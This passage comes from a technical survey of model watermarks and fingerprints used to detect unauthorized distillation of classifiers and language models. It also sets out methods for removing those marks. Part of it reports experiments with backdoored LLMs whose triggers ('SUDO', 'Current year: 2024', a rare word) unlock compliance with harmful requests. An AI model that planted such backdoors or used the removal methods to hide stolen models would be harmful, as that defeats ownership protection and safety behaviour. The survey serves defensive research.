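and the other classes share an opposite wave, so that the probabilities still add up to 1. With ε = 0.05, a picture whose ordinary probability is 90% gets an answer somewhere between 82% and 91%, depending on *p*. To anyone without *v*, these variations look like noise. The owner also trains the teacher with the altered probabilities, so that it can adapt to them.

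To check a suspect model, the owner queries it with a sample of pictures like those the distiller used, perhaps from the API's records. The owner calculates *p* for each picture, keeps those with a fairly high probability for the target class, and computes how strongly this probability oscillates at each frequency. The mark appears as a peak at *f*. The strength of the evidence is the average power in a narrow band around *f* divided by the average power elsewhere. Charette and colleagues report that 100 pictures were enough for a student with one marked teacher, and 1,000 for an ensemble of eight.

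They trained ResNet-18 teachers on half of CIFAR-10 and distilled students on the other half. With ε = 0.05, the student of a marked teacher had a clear peak at the right frequency. The peak disappeared when they read the same student with a different direction *v*. They also ranked 110 students by signal strength, ten of them distilled from a given marked teacher and 100 not. With one or two teachers in the ensemble, the cosine mark and DAWN did about equally well. With four or eight, the cosine mark ranked the right students at the top much more reliably, provided the wave was large enough. The marked teachers' accuracy was within one percentage point of that of unmarked teachers.

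A ranking shows that students trained on marked outputs tend to score higher than others, but it does not give the false-positive rate, which an owner needs when testing a single suspect model.

Charette and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the height of the peak. The bound is higher when the student's probabilities are closer, in squared difference, to those it was trained on. They infer that a student can't perform well without carrying the mark. But the theorem concerns how closely the probabilities match, while accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest probability. In the example above, a student that always gave 86% would lose the wave completely without changing how any picture is classified. Training on hard labels should also remove most of the mark, because the wave rarely changes the top class.

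### One message in two outputs

Some services return features instead of a classification. Features, also called an embedding, are a list of numbers that a network computes from an input, and customers use them for tasks such as searching for similar images. A student can learn to reproduce a teacher's features or its class scores. Karim, Feigl and colleagues (2026), in *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark*, argue that a mark in one of these outputs will not reach a student that copies the other. Their method, TwinMark, therefore writes the same 64-bit message into both. The message is a list *b* of 64 values, each +1 or −1. A secret key determines the message and everything needed to read it.

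**In the features.** The owner fixes 256 training images, called carriers. For each bit *k*, the key supplies 16 directions vₖⱼ in the space of features, each with a sign dₖⱼ. To read the bit, the owner computes

sₖ = (1/256) Σ_ℓ Σⱼ dₖⱼ (vₖⱼ · u_ℓ)²

where u_ℓ is the network's feature vector for carrier ℓ, scaled to length 1. The bit is the sign of sₖ. With just two directions, one positive and one negative, and a single carrier with the features (0.8, 0.6), the score is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28, so the bit is +1. The owner trains the teacher to make all 64 scores have the right sign by as wide a margin as possible.

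**In the class scores.** For a picture that the teacher assigns to class *c*, it adds a small pattern to the scores *z* (the logits) before the softmax:

z_served = z + α·G·C·(b ⊙ ψ_c)

ψ_c is a secret list of 64 signs for that class, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, so each class gets the message with different signs flipped. The matrices *C* and *G* spread the result over 32 secret directions among the 100 class scores, and α sets its size. The pattern moves about 2.5% of the total probability from some classes to others. Someone who holds the weights can simply leave this addition out.

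To read the message, the owner averages the suspect's scores over labelled pictures of each class, measures the averages along the 32 directions and solves for the 64 signs. One class gives only 32 equations for 64 unknowns, but the flipped signs differ between classes, so each class adds new equations, and 100 classes give 3,200. In a test with 128 bits, using the same signs for every class raised the share of wrong bits in the students from 18% to 30%.

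A message can contain errors and still identify a student. An unmarked model should get about 32 of the 64 bits right by chance. Karim and colleagues allow a false-positive rate of one in a thousand for each output and divide it between two tests. One counts the correct bits and the other gives more weight to bits with large scores. The counting test therefore has to keep its own rate below 0.05%. For a random guess,

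P(M ≥ 45) ≈ 0.078% and P(M ≥ 46) ≈ 0.031%

so 46 correct bits are the fewest that suffice.

### When a bit is safe

A student copies its teacher imperfectly, so its scores differ somewhat from the teacher's. If the teacher's score for a bit is 0.28 and the student's can differ from it by at most 0.15, the student's score is at least 0.13 and the bit is certain to be right. In general, let μₖ be the teacher's margin, meaning its score multiplied by the correct sign, and eₖ an upper bound on the difference. The bit is safe when

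μₖ > eₖ

If 46 bits pass this test, the owner is certain to detect the student. The student's architecture and training don't matter, because the condition involves only its outputs.

The result depends on how one calculates eₖ. Suppose the student's score is 0.2 too high on one carrier and 0.2 too low on another. These errors cancel in the average, but a bound that adds up their sizes still allows for a change of 0.2. Karim and colleagues first average over all the carriers and then bound the difference between the two averages. For students that copied the features, this method certified 50 to 60 bits, while bounds calculated carrier by carrier certified none.

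No such bound certified any bits for the class scores, although the measured differences were small enough to keep 569 of 640 bits across ten students. The bounds all ignored the way errors in different classes cancel.

The owner can't use the certificate to predict whether the mark will survive. Computing eₖ requires the student's outputs on the carriers, the images used to read the message, and with those outputs the owner can read the message directly. A student with a low distillation loss on the distiller's own pictures could still differ too much from the teacher on the carriers. The certificate does show why copying the features closely preserves the mark, which a success rate alone would not.

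### Ten teachers and their students

The main experiment used ten CIFAR-100 teachers, each with its own key. Teachers and students were ResNet-18 networks, and the students trained on a mixture of imitation and correct labels. They began with the same random initial weights as their teachers but received none of the trained ones:

| Student copied | Wrong bits, features | Wrong bits, class scores | Detected from features | Detected from class scores |
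|---|---|---|---|---|
| features | 3.4% | 49.5% | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| class scores | 49.8% | 11.1% | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Each mark reached only the students that copied the output that carried it. Students that copied class scores could not have acquired the mark in the features, because they never trained the part of the network from which the owner reads it. The other failure is more informative, because students that copied features also learned to classify from correct labels, yet their class scores showed no trace of the message. Shared starting weights can help a hidden trait pass from teacher to student, but they did not help here.

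Karim and colleagues then distilled five of the teachers into four other architectures, which shared no starting weights with them:

| Student | Wrong bits after copying features | Detected | Wrong bits after copying class scores | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3.4% | 5 of 5 | 5.6% | 5 of 5 |
| VGG-16 | 3.4% | 5 of 5 | 0.6% | 5 of 5 |
| MobileNetV3 | 4.1% | 5 of 5 | 22.8% | 5 of 5 |
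| ViT-S/16, pretrained on ImageNet | 4.1% | 5 of 5 | 27.8% | 4 of 5 |

That makes 39 detections out of 40. The feature mark hardly changed between architectures, but the mark in the class scores varied much more, and one of the transformers escaped detection. It had already been trained on a large collection of photographs, which resembles what a thief would do in practice. It also used larger images and smaller batches, so the cause of its higher error rate is unclear.

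Having few classes was a bigger problem. On CIFAR-10, the owner used a 32-bit message with two directions, which gives 20 equations for 32 unknowns. None of the five students that copied class scores were detectable, although four of the five teachers were. The shortage of equations explains only part of this. Without any noise, the owner would have misread 7.5% of the bits on average, but 31% of the bits read from the students were wrong.

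Marking lowered the CIFAR-100 teachers' accuracy from 62.6% to 61.4% and made their training take 2.3 times as long. The students' classification accuracy fell by less than half a point. The loss was larger for the embedding. When Karim and colleagues classified pictures by their nearest neighbours in the copied features, marked students were 4.4 points less accurate than unmarked ones. A company that sells embeddings would also notice lower accuracy in its own product, since the teachers lost 1.9 points on this measure.

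The false-positive rate holds on average over keys, but not for every key. With one new key per model, none of the unmarked teachers and students triggered a detection. When the researchers tried 100 keys on each model, one key wrongly flagged 18 of the 30 models from their class scores. Unmarked classifiers tend to make similar errors, so a key that matches those errors matches many models. An owner could catch such a key by testing it on unmarked models before using it.

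### Rotated features and removal

The feature mark depends on the coordinates in which a service reports its features. A rotation changes all the coordinates but preserves the distances and angles between feature vectors, so a search for similar images returns the same results. It also moves the features relative to the owner's secret directions, which stay fixed. When Karim and colleagues applied a random rotation to the outputs of the ten students that had copied features, 48.6% of the bits were wrong and no student was detectable.

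Aligning the suspect's features with the teacher's to undo the rotation restored detection for marked teachers, but it also flagged every unmarked teacher, because the alignment used features that already contained the message. The 256 carrier images aren't secret, and a suspect service that answers differently on just those images also escapes detection. So the evidence for the feature mark covers only thieves who serve the copied features unchanged.

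Of five published removal methods, which retrain or prune a student after the theft, four erased the mark in the class scores from all ten students, and the fifth left it detectable in all ten. The feature mark survived all five methods, but none of them retrained the layer that produces the features the owner reads. Every method lowered the students' accuracy by 11 to 19 percentage points, from about 59%. Unmarked students lost just as much, so the loss came from the methods themselves and not from removing the mark. A gentler method might reduce accuracy less.

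Jia and colleagues found that pruning alone brought an entangled mark below 20% only after the student had lost more than 40 points of accuracy. When they pruned half the units and then retrained the student, about 20% of the mark remained and accuracy had not yet dropped. On Fashion-MNIST, an attacker who tried to undo the entangling reduced the mark from 49% to 6% after guessing both of the owner's classes correctly, and to 23% after a wrong guess.

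### Later re-runs

Researchers who proposed newer schemes have re-run both the entangled mark and the cosine mark, usually with less success than their designers. *DeepTracer* tested entangled marks against three kinds of extraction with soft labels. The first starts from a few real training images and alters them, the second selects public images, and the third is DFME, which generates its own:

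| Dataset | Original: teacher | Original: student | Re-run: teacher | Re-run: altered images | Re-run: public images | Re-run: generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 87.8% | 58.1% | 100% | 63.7% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 25.7% | 18.7% | 19.4% | 79.8% | 13.0% | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.9% | 21.6% | 64.5% | 0% | 27.6% | 0.3% |

The 79.8% rate can't come from a copied mark, because the teacher gave the prescribed answer only 19.4% of the time. That student was 54% accurate and probably just predicted the target class too often. The students trained on generated images were less than 30% accurate, so their low rates are little evidence either way. The most informative result is the 0% on Fashion-MNIST with public images, where the teacher had the whole mark, though this student was only 49% accurate.

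Unlike these distillers, the original one had the teacher's exact training images. But the distiller in the 2026 comparison by Mei and colleagues had them too, and the CIFAR-10 students kept at most 15% of the mark. Lee and colleagues, who were not promoting their own scheme, found that about half of it survived on the same dataset. An owner can't count on entangling to preserve any particular share of a mark.

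The cosine mark fared worse. Karim and colleagues used its published settings, with ε = 0.05 and a frequency of 30, on their own CIFAR-100 networks. The usual test, which requires the peak to be more than eight times the background, detected nine of the ten teachers, with an average ratio of 12.2. It detected none of the students that copied class scores, whose ratio averaged 1.2. In a second comparison, with 100 new pictures per model and a false-positive rate of one in a thousand, TwinMark identified nine of ten such students and the cosine mark identified none. Only six of the ten cosine teachers were detectable under those conditions.

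The accuracy of these students was within 0.2 points of that of students with unmarked teachers, which contradicts the inference that a student needs the wave to perform well. The theorem still stands, because the students may not have matched the probabilities closely enough for its bound to apply. The set-up also differed from that of Charette and colleagues, who used ten classes and trained for 100 epochs instead of 30. The students in the re-run learned partly from correct labels, which contain no wave and push the probability of the right class towards 100%.

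## Experiments on language models

The owner of a language model can also choose between a secret trigger and a mark in the ordinary answers. A language model's ordinary answers have much more room for a mark than a classifier's, because even a short text contains hundreds of word choices. The students in these experiments started from public models that did not contain the mark, rather than from random weights. A real distiller would probably also start from a public model.

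### Secret-trigger fingerprints

*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a typical trigger set for language models. The owner fine-tunes the model to give a fixed answer, such as the Japanese word for hedgehog, to a secret key made of randomly chosen text followed by the word "FINGERPRINT". *Fingerprint Vector* (2024) uses the term "fingerprint success rate" for the watermark success rate of such keys.

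Tests of these fingerprints have mostly examined whether they survive fine-tuning. *Instructional Fingerprinting* reports that its keys survive extensive fine-tuning, while the shorter triggers of earlier work did not. But when *EverTracer* (2025) re-ran the method, the success rate fell to 0% on Llama 2 and Llama 3 after further training. The re-run planted the fingerprint with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, and *EverTracer* suggests that this may have weakened it. Either way, a fine-tuned copy starts with the fingerprint in its weights, so these results don't show whether a new student would learn it.

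Few experiments have tested distillation directly. Three recent ones used malicious backdoors instead of ownership fingerprints, but both pair a secret string with a prescribed response.

De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, distilled six backdoored Llama 2 models into a clean Llama 2 chat model. The trigger was supposed to make the model comply with harmful requests. The students learned from the teachers' full probabilities on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions. The table shows how often each model complied with 300 harmful requests:

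| Trigger | Teacher, with trigger | Student, with trigger | Student, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| one rare word | 23.3% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| any one of several words | 10.3% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| several words together | 36.7% | 3.7% | 4.3% |
| "Current year: 2024" | 21.0% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| a mention of OpenAI | 19.3% | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| "SUDO" at the end | 93.3% | 2.0% | 1.3% |

The trigger raised no student's compliance rate by more than three percentage points. Most teachers had fairly weak backdoors, so the last row is the best test, and almost none of that teacher's backdoor transferred to the student.

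De Muri and colleagues attribute this to the training data, because the trigger words occur in only about 1% of Alpaca's instructions. A random key is much rarer. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or word fragments. A key of eight tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10⁴⁰ possible values, so no ordinary or machine-written prompt will contain it by accident.

### When the training prompts contain the trigger

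Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, controlled how often the trigger appeared in the prompts used for distillation. They trained teachers from three model families to refuse any request containing the string "tq", then distilled each into a smaller model of the same family using 3,000 prompts. When none of the prompts contained "tq", the students refused requests containing "tq" no more often than requests containing other two-letter strings, to within 0.4 percentage points.

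They then added the trigger to 150 of the prompts, either at the end or at a random position. For comparison, they also trained students without a teacher, using human-written answers to the ordinary prompts and the prescribed refusal to the triggered ones. The table shows the refusal rate for "tq" minus the average rate for six other strings, in percentage points:

| Family | Trigger position | Teacher | Distilled student | Student without a teacher |
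|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | random | 45 | −3 | −1 |
| Qwen | end | 1 | 51 | 1 |
| Llama | random | 61 | 19 | 3 |
| Llama | end | 29 | 91 | 89 |
| Gemma | random | 86 | 54 | 10 |
| Gemma | end | 87 | 81 | 77 |

Students can therefore learn a trigger quite easily once it appears in their training data. When the trigger was at the end, the Llama and Gemma students hardly needed the teacher. A distiller who doesn't know the owner's keys won't supply triggered prompts, so the result without them is the relevant one for ownership fingerprints.

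The first Qwen teacher with the trigger at the end has a difference of only 1 point because it also refused 99% of requests that ended in any of the other strings. An owner who tested only the real key would count this as a perfect mark, although the refusals are hardly specific to that key. The trigger's position also matters. Gemma teachers often refused when "tq" was inside a request, but their students refused only 10% to 14% of such requests, compared with 85% to 88% of requests that ended in "tq". An owner could therefore miss an inherited trigger by testing it in the wrong position.

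### Triggers built from common words

A trigger can also reach the student in parts. De Muri and colleagues built triggers from several words that are common in the expected training data but rarely occur together. The teacher shows the hidden behaviour only when all the words appear. When only some of them do, its written answers look normal, but each word slightly raises the probability it assigns to the hidden behaviour. With such triggers, up to about 60% of the students' answers showed the hidden behaviour. Students of clean teachers complied with around 10% of the same requests, or 20% after training on mathematics.

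*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* tested whether a student needs the probabilities. The teachers refused nearly every request that contained the words "name", "difference" and "many". The students trained on either number sequences or ordinary instructions, and learned from either the teacher's text or its probabilities. These are their refusal rates when the trigger was present:

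| Student | Numbers, text | Numbers, probabilities | Instructions, text | Instructions, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.5% | 9.0% | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0% | 6.5% | 0% | 19.0% |
| Gemma-4B | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0% | 56.5% |

The students' base models refused 0% to 1.5% of the time, so training on text passed on almost nothing. This trigger was also the best of the four tested; the others were a rare word and two numbers. In both families, the larger student had the same base model as the teacher and inherited more. This is consistent with a shared start helping, though the student's size may also matter.

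Knowledge that the teachers had learned from a benchmark transferred better than backdoors did. One teacher trained on the practice questions of ARC, a school science test. A Qwen3-0.6B student then trained only on that teacher's number sequences, and its ARC score rose from 50.0% to 56.3%. With sequences from a teacher that had not studied ARC, the score fell to 47.4%. *Selective Transfer* argues that this is because benchmark training changes a teacher's probabilities in many places, while a backdoor leaves them nearly unchanged wherever the trigger is absent.

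For this reason, an owner might build fingerprint keys from common words. The evidence suggests that these keys would help against a distiller who has the weights or receives full probabilities, but would hardly help against one who collects text from a chatbot.

### How a text watermark reaches the student

Testing for a text watermark requires only a text the model has written, with no need for a trigger. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with a fingerprint test, which sends the model secret keys. The provider adds the watermark as the model chooses each token, so whoever runs the model controls whether its text is watermarked.

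In the most common scheme, which Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, used in their experiments, a secret key and the last few tokens divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The provider adds a constant δ to the scores of all the green tokens. If two words are equally likely, only one is green, and δ = 2, the probability of the green one rises from 50% to 88%. To detect the mark, the provider counts the green tokens:

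z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

*G* is the number of green tokens among *T*, and γ is the share of the vocabulary that is green. With γ = 0.5, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones. If a text contains 130, *z* is 4.2, a score that fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked texts would reach.

In such text, green words follow certain other words unusually often. A student trained on it learns the same pattern, because language models are trained to predict which words follow which. This inherited trace is called radioactivity, by analogy with a tracer substance.

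The Gumbel-max scheme avoids favouring any fixed group of tokens on average. The key and the last few tokens assign each candidate token *v* a number R_v between 0 and 1 that looks random, and the provider chooses the token with the largest value of

R_v^(1/p_v)

where p_v is the model's probability for that token. Suppose one word has a probability of 70% and another 30%, and their numbers are 0.5 and 0.9. The values are 0.37 and 0.70, so the less likely word wins. Averaged over all possible keys, the first word would still win 70% of the time. But a provider uses one key, and with that key the same few tokens always favour the same continuation, so a student can learn the pattern. Google uses a third scheme, SynthID, in its Gemini chatbot. It draws many candidate tokens and eliminates them in a tournament, with secret random values deciding each round.

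### Testing a student for radioactivity

*TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) used a test for cases where the owner has the texts on which the student trained. At each position in a text, the owner gives the student the preceding tokens and records its most likely next token. The key gives each predicted token a number *R*, and the owner adds up the tokens' scores, −ln(1 − R). For a model that never learned from the marked text, the average score is 1 per token and the total for *T* tokens follows a known distribution. The p-value is the probability that such a model would reach a total at least as high as the student's.

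Repeated phrases would distort this calculation. If a marked solution to a mathematics problem contains "the total cost" twice, the student can predict the second "cost" by copying the first. The token scores well because the watermark helped choose it, but a model that had never trained on marked text would copy it too. Sander and colleagues therefore score only the first occurrence of each sequence of preceding tokens within a text. They also count each combination of preceding tokens and predicted token only once across all texts, because repeats would get the same score and are not independent evidence.

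### Three watermarks on written reasoning

Sander and colleagues applied the test to reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer. The teacher, a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters, wrote solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems, and a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters learned from the correct ones. They compared three watermarks: Gumbel-max, SynthID and their own method, TextSeal, which switches at random between two Gumbel-max keys to make the answers more varied. All three used the last three tokens. The students' accuracy is for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

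| Watermark | Usable solutions | Student accuracy | Accuracy with 1,991 solutions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2,400 | 75.5% | 78.8% |
| Gumbel-max | 1,991 | 78.8% | 77.7% |
| SynthID | 2,408 | 75.2% | 78.8% |
| TextSeal | 2,352 | 79.9% | 81.0% |

Before training, the student's accuracy was 64.5%, so the watermarks did not noticeably reduce what it learned. All three watermarks left a clear trace. The test scored between 1.4 and 2.2 million predictions per student. For TextSeal, the p-value was about 10⁻⁸⁴, or 10⁻¹¹⁰ when the test gave more weight to positions where several tokens were plausible. With equal amounts of training data, Gumbel-max left the strongest trace.

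These figures come from conditions very favourable to the owner, who had the exact training texts and could read the student's prediction at every position. A company that logs its answers might have the texts if it can identify the customer who distilled its model, but a competitor's closed model might not reveal these predictions.

### Choosing tokens that will leave a trace

Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, tried to make the trace stronger for the same loss of quality. An ordinary green list raises the scores of all green tokens equally, including words that make little sense in the sentence. Their method uses a smaller model as a stand-in for the unknown student and asks how training on each token would change that model's total probability of choosing green tokens. In principle, this requires the inner product of two gradients for every token:

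Δ_t = ∇log q_t · ∇L

Here q_t is the stand-in's probability for token *t*, and *L* is its total probability for green tokens. The first gradient is the direction in which training on *t* moves the weights, and the second is the direction that makes green tokens more likely. Computing this for a whole vocabulary would be far too slow. Xu and colleagues assume that a change to one token's score doesn't affect the others and that all scores are equally easy to change. Up to a constant, the result is then

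Δ_t = q_t(g_t − L)

where g_t is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one. Suppose the stand-in gives one green word 60%, another green word 1% and a red word 39%, so *L* is 0.61. Their adjustments are +0.234, +0.004 and −0.238. An ordinary green list would raise the two green words by the same amount, but this method mostly leaves the unlikely one alone.

The assumption is exact only if training changes just the final layer, so the method needed a practical test. The teacher was a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model for mathematics problems and conversations, and a Qwen model of the same size for programming tasks. The stand-in was always a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The students, trained on the teacher's answers, were either the same model as the stand-in or a Llama model of similar size.

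To test a student, Xu and colleagues used newly generated texts that it had not trained on. They took *n* positions with different preceding tokens and measured the average probability *g* that the student's next token was green. An upper bound on the p-value is

p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²)

With 10,000 positions and γ = 0.5, an average of 51% gives p = 0.14, which is not significant, while 52% gives p = 0.0003. The bound is conservative, but it assumes only that the student was made without knowledge of the key.

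At the same teacher accuracy on the mathematics problems, the new method reached p = 0.01, compared with 0.09 for an ordinary green list. Xu and colleagues also trained 100 students on marked answers for each method and 100 on unmarked ones. In the hardest case, the student was a Llama model and its owner revealed only its output. With the threshold set so that no unmarked student was flagged, the new method detected 55% of the marked students and the ordinary green list 24%. With only 100 unmarked students, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 3%.

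The settings that allowed this detection also made the teacher less accurate. It solved about two thirds of the problems, compared with about 80% with weaker marks. Mixing unmarked answers into the students' training data weakened the trace for both methods, which is a problem for a company that marks only the answers it sends to suspicious customers.

The p-values here are much higher than TextSeal's, partly because the owner didn't have the training texts. When Xu and colleagues tested students on their own training texts, both methods left a very strong trace, and the new method was no longer consistently better for Llama students. Having those texts seems to matter more than which of the two methods the owner uses.

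### Gaining the skill without the watermark

Pan and colleagues asked whether a distiller can keep the teacher's skill while losing its watermark. Their teacher was GLM-4, with 9 billion parameters, and their main student was an early Llama model with 7 billion. The student trained on 200,000 of the teacher's answers, and the teacher's owner then checked the student's responses to unrelated prompts for the watermark.

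Even when no one tried to remove the watermark, its survival depended heavily on how many preceding tokens it used. With a green list that used one preceding token, the student's text gave a median p-value of about 10⁻⁵³ after 20,000 tokens. With two, it took a million tokens to reach 10⁻²³, and with three, the watermark was undetectable in a million tokens. SynthID was already undetectable with two. Longer sequences occur less often in the training data, so the student has fewer chances to learn what should follow them, and its own text contains more sequences it never saw in training.

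This seems to contradict the TextSeal result, where watermarks based on three preceding tokens clearly survived. But Sander and colleagues tested their student on sequences from its own training data, while Pan and colleagues let theirs write freely. The second student may have learned to prefer particular sequences but had little opportunity to show it.

Pan and colleagues then tested three types of removal. One rewrites the teacher's answers with a general paraphrasing model before the student trains on them. Another does the same but steers the rewriting away from an estimate of the watermark. The last leaves the training data alone and uses the estimate to correct the student's choice of words afterwards. These are the median p-values for the Llama student:

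| Watermark, preceding tokens | Tokens tested | No removal | General rewriting | Steered rewriting | Correction afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| green list, 0 | 3,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁸¹ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.80 | 0.012 |
| green list, 1 | 30,000 | 8 × 10⁻⁷⁹ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.74 | 0.012 |
| green list, 2 | 1,000,000 | 2 × 10⁻²³ | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| SynthID, 0 | 3,000 | 1 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SynthID, 1 | 30,000 | 2 × 10⁻²⁸ | 0.015 | 0.45 | 0.044 |
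| SynthID, 2 | 1,000,000 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Both kinds of rewriting damaged what the student learned. On MT-Bench, which grades written answers out of ten, the Llama student scored 2.64 before training and 3.99 after training on answers watermarked with a green list based on one preceding token. General rewriting reduced the trained student's score to 3.40, losing a little under half of the improvement, and steered rewriting reduced it to 2.94, losing more than three quarters. Correcting the student after training instead left it at 4.02, and in all the settings with this student, correction lowered the MT-Bench score by less than 5%. Pan and colleagues explain that the watermark depends only on the last few tokens, while knowledge depends on a wider context, so a correction can target the watermark with little effect on knowledge.

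Pan and colleagues conclude that both steered rewriting and correction remove the watermark thoroughly, but their figures for correction support a weaker conclusion. When the green list depended on one preceding token, the p-value after correction fell from 0.10 at 10,000 tokens to 0.012 at 30,000. If the small excess of green tokens stays constant, 300,000 tokens would lower the p-value to about 10⁻¹². They tested other students on a million tokens, so an owner might well be able to collect that much text. Steered rewriting left no such trend, but the students it produced were noticeably worse.

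A distiller can also lose a watermark without trying to. In an artificial case where a student learned from two teachers with exactly opposite green lists, neither detector found a watermark (p = 0.28 and 0.72). When one teacher used a green list and the other used SynthID, both watermarks were weaker but still detectable (p ≈ 10⁻⁸ and 0.003). Adding more teachers, each with its own random key, made every watermark harder to detect while the student's skill stayed about the same.

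### Marking behaviour instead of tokens

A watermark based on a conversational habit might survive distillation even when one based on a preference for certain tokens does not. In *Asking Back*, Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues (2026) gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model hidden instructions to end its answers with a question about the user's situation, so that anyone who trains a model on the answers also trains it on the questions. In a first test, a small Qwen model trained on the answers of a larger, watermarked Qwen model ended 99.6% of its own answers with a question mark, compared with 5.1% for a student of the unmarked teacher.

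The main experiment used 63 students: three model families, seven versions of the training data and three runs of each. All the students had about a billion parameters and had no previous training as assistants. Another language model judged whether their answers to 561 new prompts contained the marker. These are the average rates:

| Training data | Teacher | Gemma | OLMo | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
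| question after every answer | 90.9% | 80.9% | 73.6% | 41.1% |
| question after a fifth of answers | 17.9% | 15.5% | 32.0% | 16.0% |
| no marker | 0.2% | 0% | 0.7% | 1.7% |

Dividing the first row by the teacher's rate gives relative transfer rates of 88.9%, 80.9% and 45.2%. These figures cover only the nine students whose teacher had instructions to ask a question every time. The students in the second row still asked questions far more often than unmarked students, and the OLMo students did so more often than their teacher. A less obvious marker also transferred. The teacher tied a fifth of its answers to the user's aims with a phrase such as "In practice, this works best when", and the students did so in 7% to 12% of theirs, at least four times the rate of unmarked students.

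Yang and colleagues offer this as an answer to the rewriting attacks on token watermarks, but they tested only rewording of the users' prompts. This lowered the teacher's rate from 90.9% to 60.4%, and the students kept between 65% and 112% of what the teacher kept. They did not test rewriting of the teacher's answers, which is the attack Pan and colleagues used. A closing question would be easy to notice in those answers, so the experiment doesn't yet show that marked behaviour is more durable than marked tokens.

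With a token watermark, the owner can calculate how often a model that wasn't trained on the watermarked text would match the secret key by chance. The owner can't do this for how often a chatbot asks questions, because no key determines that rate and other companies' models may ask questions as often. Yang and colleagues compared their marked students with students distilled from the same teacher without the marker. An owner would also need to test students of other chatbots before treating a high rate of questions as proof of copying.

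The marker's effect on users seems small. Twenty participants talked to versions of the model with a marker in none, a fifth or half of the answers. On a five-point scale, the average rating of every marked version was within about 0.2 points of the unmarked version's. Twenty people are too few to rule out that the marker slightly annoys users, and nobody rated the version that asks a question every time.

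### Training a text watermark into the weights

An owner who releases a model's weights can't rely on a watermark that the software adds during sampling, but can instead train the model to prefer green tokens by itself. *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* (Hwang, Nasery and colleagues, 2026) calls this watermark distillation, though here owners use it to mark their own models, not to steal someone else's. The "teacher" is the original model with a watermark added to its probabilities, and the model learns to reproduce those probabilities on one kind of text, such as French. To check a suspect model, the owner asks it questions in French and counts the green tokens in its answers.

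Hwang and colleagues re-tested an earlier version of this idea on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Accuracy on French benchmarks had fallen only from 64% to 61%, but when the model wrote stories in French, their average rating by another language model fell from 7.8 to 3.7 out of ten. The damage didn't show up in the benchmarks because their multiple-choice questions don't require the model to write.

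As a remedy, Hwang and colleagues favour a green token only when its score is close to that of the model's first choice. This affects fewer words, so a single answer may contain too little evidence of the watermark, but an owner can combine the answers to many questions. With 1,000 questions and up to 200 tokens per answer, the watermark stayed detectable under some settings that barely changed the quality of the text. Under one of them, perplexity, a measure of how poorly another model predicts the text, rose by 2%, compared with 11% when the same total boost was given to randomly chosen green tokens.

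They checked that the mark survives different sampling settings and system prompts, lower numerical precision, pruning and further fine-tuning on French conversations. Their threat model does not include distilling the marked model into a new student. A student trained on the model's French answers might well inherit the mark, since Pan and colleagues found a strong trace in students when the green list depended on few preceding tokens. But the new method favours fewer tokens, which should make the trace weaker. A student trained only on English answers would have little chance to learn the mark.

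## Tests that identify a copied classifier without a watermark

An owner who never embedded a watermark, or whose watermark disappeared in distillation, can still compare a suspect classifier with their own. Every trained network has unplanned traits, such as the particular mistakes it makes and which images it classifies with more confidence. A student that imitates the network may acquire these natural fingerprints too. Testing for them doesn't require changing the model, so it doesn't reduce its accuracy and works for models already in use.

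The disadvantage is that these tests have no random key from which to calculate the false-positive rate. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Queries, Representation & Detection* that the owner has to measure this rate on unrelated models instead.

### Dataset inference

Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021), in *Dataset Inference*, look for traces of the owner's training data. Training tends to push a classifier's decision boundary, where its answer changes from one class to another, away from the training examples, so a training picture is usually farther from the boundary than a new picture. If a student copies the teacher's boundary closely enough, the teacher's training pictures should also be farther from the student's boundary, even if the student never saw them.

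A linear model shows where the extra room comes from. Suppose each input has some entries that determine its label and *D* further entries of random noise with variance σ². The label *y* is +1 or −1, and the margin is *y* times the model's score. After one pass over the data, the weights on the noise entries are

w = Σᵢ yᵢnᵢ

where nᵢ is the noise in training example *i*. A training example's own noise is one of the terms in this sum, and multiplying it by itself adds Dσ² to the example's margin on average. A fresh example meets only unrelated noise, which averages out to zero. The expected difference in margin is therefore Dσ². A linear student that recovers the teacher's weights inherits this difference without seeing the training data.

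With 50,000 training examples and 900 noise entries, the difference is less than a seventh of the random variation between examples, so one picture provides almost no evidence. Testing even this linear model would take hundreds of pictures. Maini and colleagues often needed only ten for deep networks, which therefore seem to memorise more.

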